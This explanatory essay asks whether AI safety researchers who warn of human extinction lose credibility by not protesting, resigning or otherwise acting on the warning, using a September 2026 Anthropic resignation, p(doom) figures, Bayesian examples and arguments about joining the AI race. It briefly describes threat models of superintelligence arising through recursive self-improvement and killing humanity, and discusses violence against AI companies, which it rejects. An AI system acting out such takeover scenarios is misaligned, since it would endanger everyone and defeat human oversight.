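# Whether AI safety researchers lose credibility when they do not act on their stated belief in extinction risk

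## What is the complaint, and against whom is it made?

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) say that it could kill everyone. This is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Most who give this warning neither protest nor resign, and some work on making AI more capable. Critics have drawn conclusions from this gap between warning and conduct for years. In September 2026, a resignation at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, brought the argument to a mass audience.

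### The September 2026 statements

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in a thread on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from vast amounts of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Both are frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models in the world. In the thread, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes at length, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. He denied that this was a marketing stunt and said that executives and senior researchers sounded calmer in the press than in private. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) dates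 the thread to Monday, but the Associated Press report in ABC11's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) and most other outlets date it to Tuesday.

Coxon raised the obvious reply himself: "if they truly believe this, why are they still building it?" His answer differed by company. At OpenAI, he wrote, many people had not absorbed what was at stake. At Anthropic they had, but they expected no one else to act responsibly and so felt bound to reach superintelligence first, whatever the risk. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability.)

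Coxon's accusation was narrower than many summaries of it. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the safety work at both companies inadequate given the pressure around it, but did not call it fake. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what racing would force the company to do later.

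Then current employees agreed with him. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to hold the aims and values people want them to have. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he replied, and he put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Scripps News' *'Gambling with our lives'* mistakenly gives his figure as under 10%. Hindustan Times and Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) both quote the post with its greater-than sign.

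Hubinger soon clarified in a second post that he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and each round speeds up the next. When CNN asked Anthropic for comment, the company pointed to that post.

Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote his own thread in a personal capacity. He said AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". According to Nolan, Marks said they carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Joe Benton, a third safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's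 account "broadly accurate".

Coxon's thread passed 150 million views, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. Jan Leike's similar post on resigning from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", reached about one million in two days. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since the American public had turned against data centres by the time Coxon posted, and adds that Coxon's larger audience is no evidence that his claim deserves more belief than Sharma's.

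Reactions did not split along party lines. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development. David Sacks, who chairs the President's council of science advisers, wanted Anthropic's planned stock-market listing halted until someone had investigated the claims. Emil Michael, chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, which was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time, dismissed the affair as a "doom loop". Many observers saw Hubinger's post as either a blunder or fear marketing ahead of the listing. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complained that Coxon had not told the public what to do, although Coxon had mentioned pacing agreements between American companies and, if those failed to prevent a global race, a temporary ban on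 improving what models can do.

### What the numbers mean, and what credibility is

Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a p(doom), the field's term for a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The software engineer Sean Goedecke writes in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that the abbreviation has been in use since around 2010. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk, has put his at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

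These figures measure different things. Hubinger was talking about the death of every human within ten years, while Amodei's phrase has no deadline and could cover outcomes that leave most people alive. There is also no settled method for estimating such a number. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that Hinton told CNN that people who give one are "just making a wild guess".

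Someone with a p(doom) of 10% also thinks survival is nine times as likely as catastrophe, which is far from expecting doom. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how differently the same number sounds inside and outside the AI companies. To a researcher it can be shorthand for deep uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but to most other people it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing, before takeoff, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Much of the disagreement about researchers' conduct starts with this difference, because a listener who hears "will" when the speaker said "could" will expect far more drastic behaviour.

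Credibility is how far an audience believes a speaker to be competent, sincere and unbiased. Listeners can judge these qualities separately. A listener may think Hubinger is an excellent judge of AI systems but suspect that he says what suits his employer, or may trust his honesty completely but think his forecast is worthless. Coxon was evidently addressing bias when he told Axios that he had nothing left to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested (become his to keep), though he still owns shares in OpenAI.

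### Three complaints

People who say that AI safety researchers don't act on their warnings may be making any of three complaints, and they easily shift from one to another.

The inaction objection is that people who say AI might kill everyone cannot really believe it, because they do not protest, resign or do anything drastic, as people who believed it would. Matt Ball made this argument in *No one truly believes in God ... or the Singularity* (27 March 2026), well before Coxon's thread. He had come across forecasters who expected AI to make humans obsolete, or kill them, within a few years. Ball wrote that these "AI End-Time Doomers" were all living as they had five, ten or twenty years before. He makes the same argument about Western religious believers, who he thinks would look forward to dying if they were truly certain of bliss after death.

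The psychologist Paul Bloom came to a similar suspicion after questioning a computer science professor. *You can't really bet on doom*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, quotes Bloom's account. At a festival panel, the professor gave a 99% chance that AI would make humanity extinct in about ten years. Bloom asked him afterwards whether he was saving for retirement or for his children's education, and the professor avoided the questions. Bloom guessed that the professor's views had no effect on how he lived and that he did not want to admit it.

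A second complaint is that the danger is not real, because the researchers do not act as if it were. Rejecting a claim because the person who makes it does not live by it is called a *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". *You can't really bet on doom* attributes something close to this to two economists, Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen, who have often challenged believers in AI catastrophe to bet money on it and, by the essay's account, have frequently cited the believers' unwillingness as a reason to dismiss their ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing did much to found the field of AI safety, did accept a bet with Caplan. Caplan gave him $100 up front, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity still exists in 2030, 13 years after the bet.

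Many people reject the risk without appealing to researchers' conduct. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that enlarging today's language models will not be enough. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, said after Coxon's thread that he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans. Both claims are about machines, so researchers' conduct makes them neither stronger nor weaker. On the opposite side of the debate, If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a page that accompanies a book calling for a halt to the race, also sets aside the motives of chief executives because they "don't bear on the facts about how smart machines would behave".

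The remaining complaint is that people who sincerely believe the warning are contributing to the danger anyway. The philosopher Émile P. Torres made this complaint in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), two years before Coxon resigned. Torres's main example was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had called advanced AI by far the biggest risk of the century and was among the first to sign a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. He had also invested early in DeepMind and led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic. Torres asked why people who are so worried take part in the race, pay for it and found the companies competing in it.

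Newport moved from one complaint to another during 2026, which shows how close the complaints are. Before Coxon's resignation, he argued in *Dear AI Companies* that if the companies believe their products might destroy humanity, they must stop at once and spend everything they have on stopping the others; if they do not believe it, they are frightening millions of people for money. On 9 September, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he took the staff at their word, which made him angrier. In the follow-up on superintelligence, he wrote that conversations with people connected to the companies had increasingly persuaded him that futurist conviction drives much of their irresponsible behaviour.

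A critic cannot consistently make both charges against the same person at the same time, because someone who does not believe the warning may be a liar but is not knowingly gambling with everyone's life. Critics who object to inaction doubt the person's sincerity. Critics who allege wrongdoing accept that sincerity, and it is less obvious how their charge should affect how far anyone listens, though Torres was certain that governments should stop listening to the people most responsible for the race and listen to someone else. Stanciuc looked at the same facts as Newport and saw "not hypocrisy but a trap", in which everyone thinks the danger is real and nobody thinks that stopping alone would help.

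### Who stands accused, and of failing to do what

"Doomer" and "AI researcher" are both used loosely. Goedecke, who defends the sincerity of the people these terms describe, says in a footnote that he uses "AI researcher" interchangeably with "AI safetyist" and "rationalist" for anyone who thinks there is a chance that AI kills everyone. The strength of the complaint depends heavily on which of these people it is aimed at.

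Executives and founders have the most power to change course, and most of the evidence in Torres's essay concerns them. Elon Musk signed the 2023 pause letter and announced a new AI company, xAI, four months later. Sam Altman said in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world. Below them are the staff who make models more capable. Coxon was one of these until he left, and his work on pretraining contributed to capability about as directly as any job can.

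Hubinger and Marks, who stayed at Anthropic, are AI safety researchers. They work to prevent harm from advanced AI at a company that also builds it. Hubinger says his job includes showing how Anthropic's alignment methods could fail. The person who resigned in the episode that revived the argument had instead been making models more powerful.

Academics, forecasters and staff of independent organisations have no post at a frontier company to give up, so complaints against them tend to be about their private lives. For example, Bloom asked his professor about a pension, and Ball's forecasters were accused of living as they always had.

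Critics demand a range of actions. The mildest is speaking plainly, and some of the sharpest demands for it come from within the safety camp. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* describes politicians who took an AI safety bill for an attempt by established firms to shut out newcomers. The essay finds their confusion reasonable, because people who really thought everyone was going to die would hardly ask for annual reporting requirements. Signing a public statement is a slightly bigger step. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed one calling on the US government to develop ways of slowing AI development. Joining a protest takes time and may harm a researcher's reputation. Resigning means giving up a salary and, for anyone in Coxon's position, unvested shares. Coxon asked researchers at the companies whether they should keep their heads down or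 "take this moment to call for different conditions", but he did not insist that they resign.

The most extreme test of belief is violence. Goedecke reports that some readers of Coxon's thread refused to accept that anyone could hold such a belief, reasoning that a person who did would be "bombing datacenters" instead of writing posts on social media. Without recommending violence, these readers took its absence as proof of disbelief, a test that almost everyone who has ever warned of a catastrophe would fail. The milder tests give less predictable results. Hubinger met the demand for plain speech about as fully as an employee can when he said in public that his employer had no plan for the thing most likely to kill everyone, and he kept his job.

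## Does not protesting show that a researcher does not believe the risk?

The inaction objection also occurs to people who share the researchers' fears. Holly Elmore organises protests for a pause in AI development, and for a long time she doubted how committed the AI safety community was, because its members seemed so reluctant to take to the streets. Elmore, Miles and jacobjacob, in *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, published her reasoning in October 2023 as part of a conversation with Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. Most people assume, she said, that if they knew of a danger to the whole world that others had missed, they would be out protesting. *Why aren't we protesting AI acceleration in the street?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the same question to anyone who thinks the race between AI companies will soon wipe out humanity,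 especially if they live in San Francisco. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Many AI safety researchers belong to it.)

### The argument and its hidden premises

Written out, the objection is short.

1. If this researcher believed that AI might kill everyone, they would protest.
2. They do not protest.
3. Therefore they do not believe it.

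The conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects it must reject a premise. Often nobody disputes that the researcher stays at home. The claim that a believer would protest is much less secure, because it holds only if several other things are true of the same person:

- (a) they think protest would lower the risk;
- (b) they think their own presence would make a difference;
- (c) they know of nothing better to do with the same time and reputation;
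- (d) they think protest is morally allowed;
- (e) they do what they judge best.

Whether researchers protest depends on their opinions on these points, even where those opinions are mistaken. Someone who wrongly thinks that marches are useless will stay at home however frightened they are. Not protesting therefore shows only that at least one of six premises is false, and the researcher's belief in the risk is only one of them. A critic who finds each of the five hidden premises fairly likely should still hesitate to infer disbelief, because if each has an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

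### Would protest lower the risk?

Research on protest in general gives some reason to think it works, so a researcher who says that protest never changes anything has a weak case. Dickens (2025), in *Do Protests Work?*, reviewed only the best-designed studies of protest outcomes and was 90% confident that protests work in certain contexts, though he was unsure how far the results generalise. *Go Mobilize* looks for lessons in the European campaigns against genetically modified crops, which won a de facto moratorium.

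It is more reasonable to doubt that the change would be good. In the 2023 conversation, Miles thought there was at least a 20% chance that any given policy he might shout for would make things worse, and he felt that shouting for it anyway was almost dishonest. He came to accept that a pause would be better than no pause, but he still was not convinced that campaigning for one would make the world better. By contrast, an organiser of another protest that October was unsure about a pause but fairly sure that campaigning for it was good.

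A commenter on *Alistair's shortform* explained why a person might block roads over the climate but not over AI. The commenter argued that even clumsy climate policy usually cuts some carbon dioxide, while clumsy AI policy might not reduce the danger at all. The commenter also saw no expert consensus on extinction from AI comparable to the one on warming. Someone replied that the case for a moratorium does not depend on certainty about extinction, and cited a 2021 survey in which the median estimate of existential risk among 44 AI risk researchers was 32.5%.

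Many researchers expect protest to do harm because they fear a race. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) collected the reasons people had given her for not trying to slow AI down. One was that campaigners would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies, so somebody worse would build advanced AI first. Grace answered with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. If building is safe, each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then supposed that if either player builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed and each player loses ten units. Against a rival who holds back, building now loses one unit on average and holding back loses nothing. Against a rival who builds, building loses six on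 average and holding back loses ten. Each player should therefore copy the other, and a campaign that persuaded both to stop would leave both better off.

The result depends on the numbers. With Grace's payoffs, holding back alongside a cautious rival is the better choice only if the chance of catastrophe is above 45%. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" might be far below that. But Grace says that she made the payoffs up and that extinction would be much more than ten times as bad as the burden of doing the research. If extinction counts as a loss of a hundred units instead of ten, the threshold falls to about 8%. A sincere believer could reasonably decide either way, and one who thinks the race is unavoidable has no reason to march for a pause.

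Grace also thinks her colleagues exaggerate how radical restraint would be, because societies have held back valuable technologies many times for safety or ethical reasons. Her examples include human cloning and human trials of strep A vaccines. The US regulator banned those trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing 500,000 people a year.

### Would one more person matter?

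sammyboiz (2024), in *Why hasn't there been any significant AI protest*, wondered why effective altruists did not protest more, when so many people were repeating that the risk of extinction was 10%. A commenter called titotal answered that effective altruism is a small and odd movement, and that a protest made up only of its members would be "pathetically small".

This is a better excuse for a student than for a well-known scientist. *Why aren't we protesting AI acceleration in the street?* argues that one AI safety researcher interviewed on camera would show that experts were worried, and that marching would make experts' own warnings more believable. Later research has measured how protest affects trust in scientists. Each person also matters more when turnout is small. Elmore said she took up organising because nobody else in the San Francisco area was willing to do public advocacy, and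 that she would gladly have joined someone else's campaign.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the stakes favour the critics. Suppose a march of 1,000 people lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 9.99%. Each marcher's share of that reduction is one in ten million. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected 800 lives saved by an afternoon's effort. A 20% chance that the march does equal harm instead, like the one that worried Miles, would reduce the expected benefit to 480 lives. The benefit would fall to zero only if the possible harm were four times as large as the possible good. Uncertainty about whether protest helps is therefore a weaker excuse for not protesting than it sounds, at least for someone who thinks protest will probably do some good.

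But very few people make decisions by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous stake. The calculation may suggest what a believer ought to do, but it doesn't show how a believer would actually behave, which is what the critic needs to show.

### Time, access and reputation

Many researchers think they can do more good through technical work than by protesting. Miles made the more general claim that technology does more than activism to determine what is politically possible. For instance, reliable contraception may have done more for women than campaigning did, and cheap clean energy may do more for the climate. Elmore mostly agreed, but thought that this moment was an exception because campaigners could give the technical work more time to succeed. Few people can do that work, and many more could campaign. The speakers compared the preference for technical work to a school group project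 in which doing everything yourself seems easier than getting the others to help.

Comparative advantage is a good reason for a skilled researcher not to become a full-time organiser, but it does not explain why that researcher never goes to a march. A four-hour march takes up 0.2% of a 2,000-hour working year, so something besides time must be keeping such people away.

Researchers who do not protest may want to avoid antagonising the AI companies. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* illustrates how close AI safety researchers and AI companies were by imagining a world in which oil companies and environmental activists go to the same parties and Greta Thunberg might become a coal baron. People in that position worry that a public campaign would betray their friends and that they would lose their influence over how the companies treat safety. Some of them call such campaigning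 "defecting". Grace objects to the word because she thinks companies have no moral right to endanger the world, so asking them to slow down does not break a bargain. If researchers are afraid of retaliation, she thinks they should say so. She adds that many people outside the AI safety community could campaign without betraying anyone.

Elmore believed the biggest obstacle was researchers' fear for their job prospects. She did not know how justified the fear was and suspected people exaggerated it because it suited them. Another participant in Elmore and colleagues' conversation called it "straightforward cowardice". The participant granted that people might need to stay in the room to have influence, but thought they usually came up with this reason afterwards. The fear is not evidence of disbelief, because a researcher who expects a catastrophe and thinks only insiders can prevent it has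 a strong motive to protect their access. But an insincere researcher would give the same reason, so the audience cannot use it to judge sincerity.

Fear for their reputation affects what people say as well as whether they protest. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern any of them raised was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that their own worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, possibly starting within three years. Soares concludes that many people who understand the danger are too timid, and that listeners respond well to bluntness. As evidence, he reports that five of about seven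 national security professionals whom he and his co-author approached strongly praised the book. This was a small and selected group, and Soares says that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment.

Distaste also keeps people away from protests. Miles's sign at a protest outside Meta's San Francisco building in September 2023 read "Careful Now", because he could not think of much else that he fully endorsed and that would fit on a sign. He compared careful reasoning to work in a semiconductor clean room and politics to mud wrestling, and feared that the habits of politics would contaminate the reasoning. This is a moral scruple about honesty, and it is the only serious reason to doubt that lawful protest is morally allowed. Elmore replied that a slogan can be vague without being false. "Pause AI" gives a direction, and nobody expects a placard to contain the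 details. She acknowledged that getting a message across was hard. The protesters at Meta urged the company not to release its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and some people on Twitter took this as an insult to foreign engineers.

None of these reasons requires the researcher to have judged that staying at home is best. Miles said that he was just not the kind of person who goes to protests. Grace has met many people who accept the argument about AI but have not let it affect what they do, and she found that it was not hard to help them act. She also describes a friend who says he wants to go to the beach but keeps finding obstacles, such as a package that is coming or the chance of wind. Sometimes such a friend does not want to go, but sometimes he has a habit of looking for reasons why things cannot happen. Grace finds the same habit in conversations about slowing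 AI. Of all the hidden premises, the assumption that people do what they judge best is the most at odds with everyday life, where people smoke even though they know that smoking kills.

### How much can a listener learn from silence?

A listener cannot tell which of these reasons applies, and has to judge by how often sincere and insincere people behave the same way. Soares faced this problem with SB 1047, the California AI safety bill whose modest demands he had found unconvincing. After the governor vetoed it, a friend who had helped write it thought it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it had been too timid. Soares admits that the veto did not help decide between the two views, since either could explain it.

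Bayes' rule makes this exact. It gives the probability of a claim after some new evidence, and the answer depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Take 1,000 people who warn that AI might kill everyone, and suppose that 800 of them mean it and 200 do not. Suppose also that 5% of the sincere people protest and 1% of the insincere ones do. (All these numbers are invented.) There are then 40 sincere protesters and 2 insincere ones, and 760 sincere and 198 insincere people stay at home. For a speaker who does not protest, the chance of sincerity is

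P(sincere | no protest) = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.99) = 0.760 / 0.958 ≈ 0.79

The listener starts with an 80% estimate that the speaker believes the risk, and lowers it by less than one percentage point when the speaker does not protest. If the speaker does protest, the estimate rises to 40 out of 42, or about 95%.

Signing a public letter takes less effort than protesting. Suppose that, in a group of 800 sincere and 200 insincere people, 30% of the sincere and 90% of the insincere do not sign. The non-signers are then 240 sincere and 180 insincere people, so the chance that a non-signer is sincere is only about 57%.

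| What the listener learns | Sincere speakers who do this | Insincere speakers who do this | Chance of sincerity (80% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not protest | 95% | 99% | 79% |
| Protests | 5% | 1% | 95% |
| Does not sign the letter | 30% | 90% | 57% |
| Signs the letter | 70% | 10% | 97% |

A listener should therefore give more weight to someone's failure to do something easy than to their failure to do something demanding. Most sincere people also avoid demanding acts, so avoiding them is weak evidence of insincerity. Even if no insincere person ever protested, a speaker's failure to protest could not lower a listener's confidence in their sincerity from 80% to 50% unless three-quarters of sincere people protested. Critics who treat not protesting as damning must be assuming a rate like that. Many outsiders probably do, if Elmore is right that people picture themselves protesting.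 A listener who starts at 80%, and expects 60% of sincere speakers and 1% of insincere ones to protest, will drop to 62% when a speaker does not. Someone who knows how rarely believers protest will barely change their estimate.

In the table, signing looks like slightly better evidence than protesting, but this depends on the assumption that few insincere people sign. Acts that take little effort are easy to fake. If 40% of insincere speakers signed to look good, a signature would raise the chance that a speaker is sincere to only about 88%, and its absence would lower it to about 67%. This is why people value costly signals, which are acts that a sincere person would find worth the sacrifice and an insincere person usually would not.

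Not signing a real letter is also harder to interpret than not signing the invented one. An employee who did not sign the July 2026 letter on slowing AI development may doubt the danger, but they may also think a slowdown would hand the lead to China, dislike the wording, or fear their manager. Nobody has measured how many believers refused for such reasons, so the equivalent of the example's 30% is unknown for this letter. Skipping several acts is stronger evidence of disbelief than skipping one. With the figures in the table, the probability that a speaker believes in the risk falls to about 31% if they skip two independent easy acts. In practice the omissions are seldom independent, because the same cautious temperament or employer can explain all of them.

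Private choices, such as the retirement savings Paul Bloom asked the professor about, can be a better test of belief than protest because they do not depend on whether marches work or whether one more marcher matters. A person who is 99% sure of dying within ten years has little use for a pension that starts in twenty, so regular payments into one would suggest that the 99% was not a literal estimate. The same payments would be consistent with a p(doom) of 10%, since that person sees a 90% chance of needing the pension.

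### "If you believed it, you would be violent"

Some critics make the same argument about violence instead of protest. *You can't trust violence*, an essay from spring 2026, complains that people who fear extinction are regularly told they would be bombing AI companies if they meant it. The essay appeared after an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The accused man had reportedly posted 34 messages on a public chat server run by the campaign group PauseAI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. PauseAI condemned the attack and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

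The absence of violence is almost no evidence about whether a researcher is sincere. Suppose one sincere believer in 100,000 would commit an attack and no insincere one would. A listener who is 80% confident that a speaker is sincere should then lower that confidence by less than a thousandth of a percentage point on learning that the speaker has not committed one. The argument must therefore rest on the claim that belief in the risk commits a person to violence, whatever believers actually do. That claim needs the same unstated premises as before, and in this case the premises that violence would be effective and that it would be morally permissible are both false.

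In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) argues that an attack would not reduce the danger, however certain the attacker was of it. A ban on superintelligence would have to hold everywhere, because a system built in one country could kill people in all of them. No single person or company is essential to the race. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, Yudkowsky writes, Google would replace him, and if a government ruined one company, the others would buy the chips. Yudkowsky asks how sure parents would have to be that their child had terminal cancer before they started killing puppies, and answers that it does not matter, because killing puppies does not cure cancer.

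Violence would probably also make things worse. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* argues that an attack would brand the whole movement as extremist and turn a policy debate into a security matter that officials would handle in secret. Companies would shut out critics and outside auditors, and the Chinese government, whose cooperation any global agreement needs, would refuse to deal with a movement linked to violence. One commenter doubted the damage would spread so far, since radical environmentalists do not seem to have hurt mainstream climate activism much. Another pointed out that people who favour violence are unlikely to argue for it in public, so essays like this one are rarely corrected.

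The historical evidence favours peaceful methods, though it has gaps. *You can't trust violence* cites Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's book *Why Civil Resistance Works*, which found nonviolent campaigns more successful, but notes that they studied movements for independence or regime change, not campaigns for a particular policy. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, who had reviewed research on protest, was 80% confident that violent protests do not work and 40% confident that they backfire. Another objected that few scholars want to publish the opposite finding, and that groups which win by force tend to downplay it afterwards. These doubts weaken the general claim that violence fails, but they give little reason to think it would work against a heavily funded industry that is spread over several countries and can replace its staff.

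The moral objection to violence does not depend on any of this. Elmore held that people should keep a "deontological side constraint" against violence, a rule they do not break even when breaking it seems likely to bring a better result. One reason she gave is that desperate people always find such exceptions tempting. A person who accepts the rule will refuse to attack anyone whether their p(doom) is 10% or 90%, so we cannot infer their p(doom) from the refusal. Yudkowsky distinguishes unlawful attacks from the force behind a law, which people can foresee and avoid. In 2023 he drew a drastic conclusion from his belief in extinction risk, calling for an international ban by treaty that states would enforce, if diplomacy failed, by destroying an illegal data centre from the air.

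People who feared nuclear war after 1945 built a system of treaties and inspections that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. As Yudkowsky points out, they did not attack the owners of uranium mines, and their contemporaries did not demand such attacks as proof of sincerity. He also accuses some supporters of rapid AI development of taunting their opponents with the argument that sincere believers would turn to violence. He says they do this because they expect violence to help their own side. That may be unfair to many who use the argument, but the test is perverse, because the only way to pass it is to commit a crime that would discredit the warning.

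### From the researcher's conduct to the risk itself

Even if a critic shows that a researcher is insincere, concluding from this that AI is safe would be a *tu quoque* fallacy. A doctor who smokes may be a hypocrite, but cigarettes still cause cancer.

Yudkowsky attacks a related mistake, the appeal to consequences. He says some people reason that because belief in extinction could justify violence, the belief must be false. He mocks this as the idea that the laws of physics rule out any outcome that somebody could use to argue for violence.

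A researcher's conduct can still be relevant when an audience has no other way to judge the warning. Someone who can follow the technical argument for the risk can assess it without knowing whether the researcher protests. Most people cannot follow it, and a p(doom) comes with no method they could check, so they rely on the researcher's judgement. They can do that only if the researcher is reporting it honestly, and evidence of insincerity is therefore a good reason for them to give the warning less weight.

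The reduction in a listener's risk estimate is usually modest. A listener might put the risk at 10% if sure that an expert was sincere and at 2% if sure that the expert was not. At 80% confidence in the expert's sincerity, the listener's estimate is 8.4%. Learning that the expert does not protest lowers it to about 8.3%, and learning that the expert did not sign a letter that took little effort to sign lowers it to about 6.6%. A listener who concludes from either omission that there is no risk has overreacted and overlooked everyone else's testimony. Grace wrote in 2022 that the median machine learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5% to 10%. Those answers would be just as informative if one prominent campaigner turned out to be insincere.

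The philosopher G. A. Cohen examined a similar gap between belief and conduct in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). He asked whether people who think justice requires equality can reconcile that belief with keeping much more than an equal share in an unequal society. Cohen, an egalitarian himself, did not treat their wealth as a refutation of equality. He went through the excuses they might give, including that one person's gift would make almost no difference.

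That excuse is weaker for the rich egalitarian than for the AI researcher. Money given to a poor family helps that family even if nobody else gives anything. Yudkowsky argues that stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, whereas stopping one coal plant keeps some carbon dioxide out of the air. A researcher who acts alone may therefore achieve nothing. The excuse is less convincing as a reason not to join a campaign for an international ban, because such a campaign needs large numbers and every potential member could stay away for the same reason.

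The two beliefs also differ in kind, because equality is a moral principle and "AI might kill everyone" is a forecast. Someone who never gives up anything for a principle gives others reason to ask whether they hold it. But people can accept a forecast and do nothing about it because they feel helpless, are selfish, or hope that someone else will deal with it. A researcher who does nothing may deserve blame for any of these, but the blame would make sense only if the researcher believed the forecast.

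## Can someone who thinks AI may kill everyone consistently help to build it?

In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much AI safety research, to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's entire future at 10 percent or more. He thought that Anthropic itself might cause the catastrophe, that nobody had an adequate plan for preventing one, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. One reader was astonished that he wrote what looked like a complete case against working at Anthropic and then took the job.

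A researcher who stays away from a protest leaves the risk unchanged, but one who works at a frontier AI company may increase it. Shyness or lack of time can explain why someone doesn't protest, but not why they would apply for a demanding job and do it for years. Someone who doubts that protest achieves anything can still refuse to help build the technology they fear. Many people also think it worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, so they will want a better excuse for working at such a company than for not protesting.

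Some jobs contribute more to the AI race than others. Coxon's work on pretraining made models more powerful, while safety research also contributes, but less directly. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A model that reliably does what people ask is both safer and easier to sell, so people have long disputed whether this method "really" was safety research. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) mentions the dispute, and Anthropic thinks it was.

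Critics often confuse whether a researcher's choice fits their stated beliefs with whether the choice is right. Only the first question bears on the researcher's sincerity. A surgeon may be badly wrong that a dangerous operation will save a patient, but nobody would conclude from this that the surgeon doesn't believe the patient has the disease.

### "The race will happen anyway"

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says that AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and calls the company's decision to build it anyway "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, the company would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others.

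Goedecke writes that many people who think this way expect the first AI that can improve itself to pull so far ahead that it could stop every rival project. Someone who believes this, and thinks they could align such a system, has reason to work day and night and to dread another company getting there first. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes a related argument, quoted by Willison (2026), that people will need powerful, aligned AI to protect infrastructure and stop rogue agents. He adds, though, that racing at all costs seems absurd once one takes in the stakes.

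Coxon called Anthropic's belief that only it would act responsibly a "hubristic gamble", according to Gamereactor's *Artificial Intelligence "could kill us all by the end of the decade"*. An example with invented numbers shows how joining the race could either lower or raise the risk. Suppose a careless company is going to build superintelligence, with a 30% chance of catastrophe. A careful company, whose system would carry a 20% risk, then joins the race with an even chance of winning. The overall risk falls to 25%. But if competition makes both companies hurry, adding six percentage points to the risk from each system, the overall risk is 31%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

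The careful company must also actually be safer than its rivals. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* asks why an "intelligence explosion" would make everyone safer just because it started at Anthropic. This is difficult to answer, since Evan Hubinger has admitted that the company has no plan for aligning a superintelligence. Mint also quotes Amjad Masad, head of the software company Replit, who expects bottlenecks to hold AI back for years. If he is right, the company that wins the race may never be able to stop its rivals, and there is less reason to hurry.

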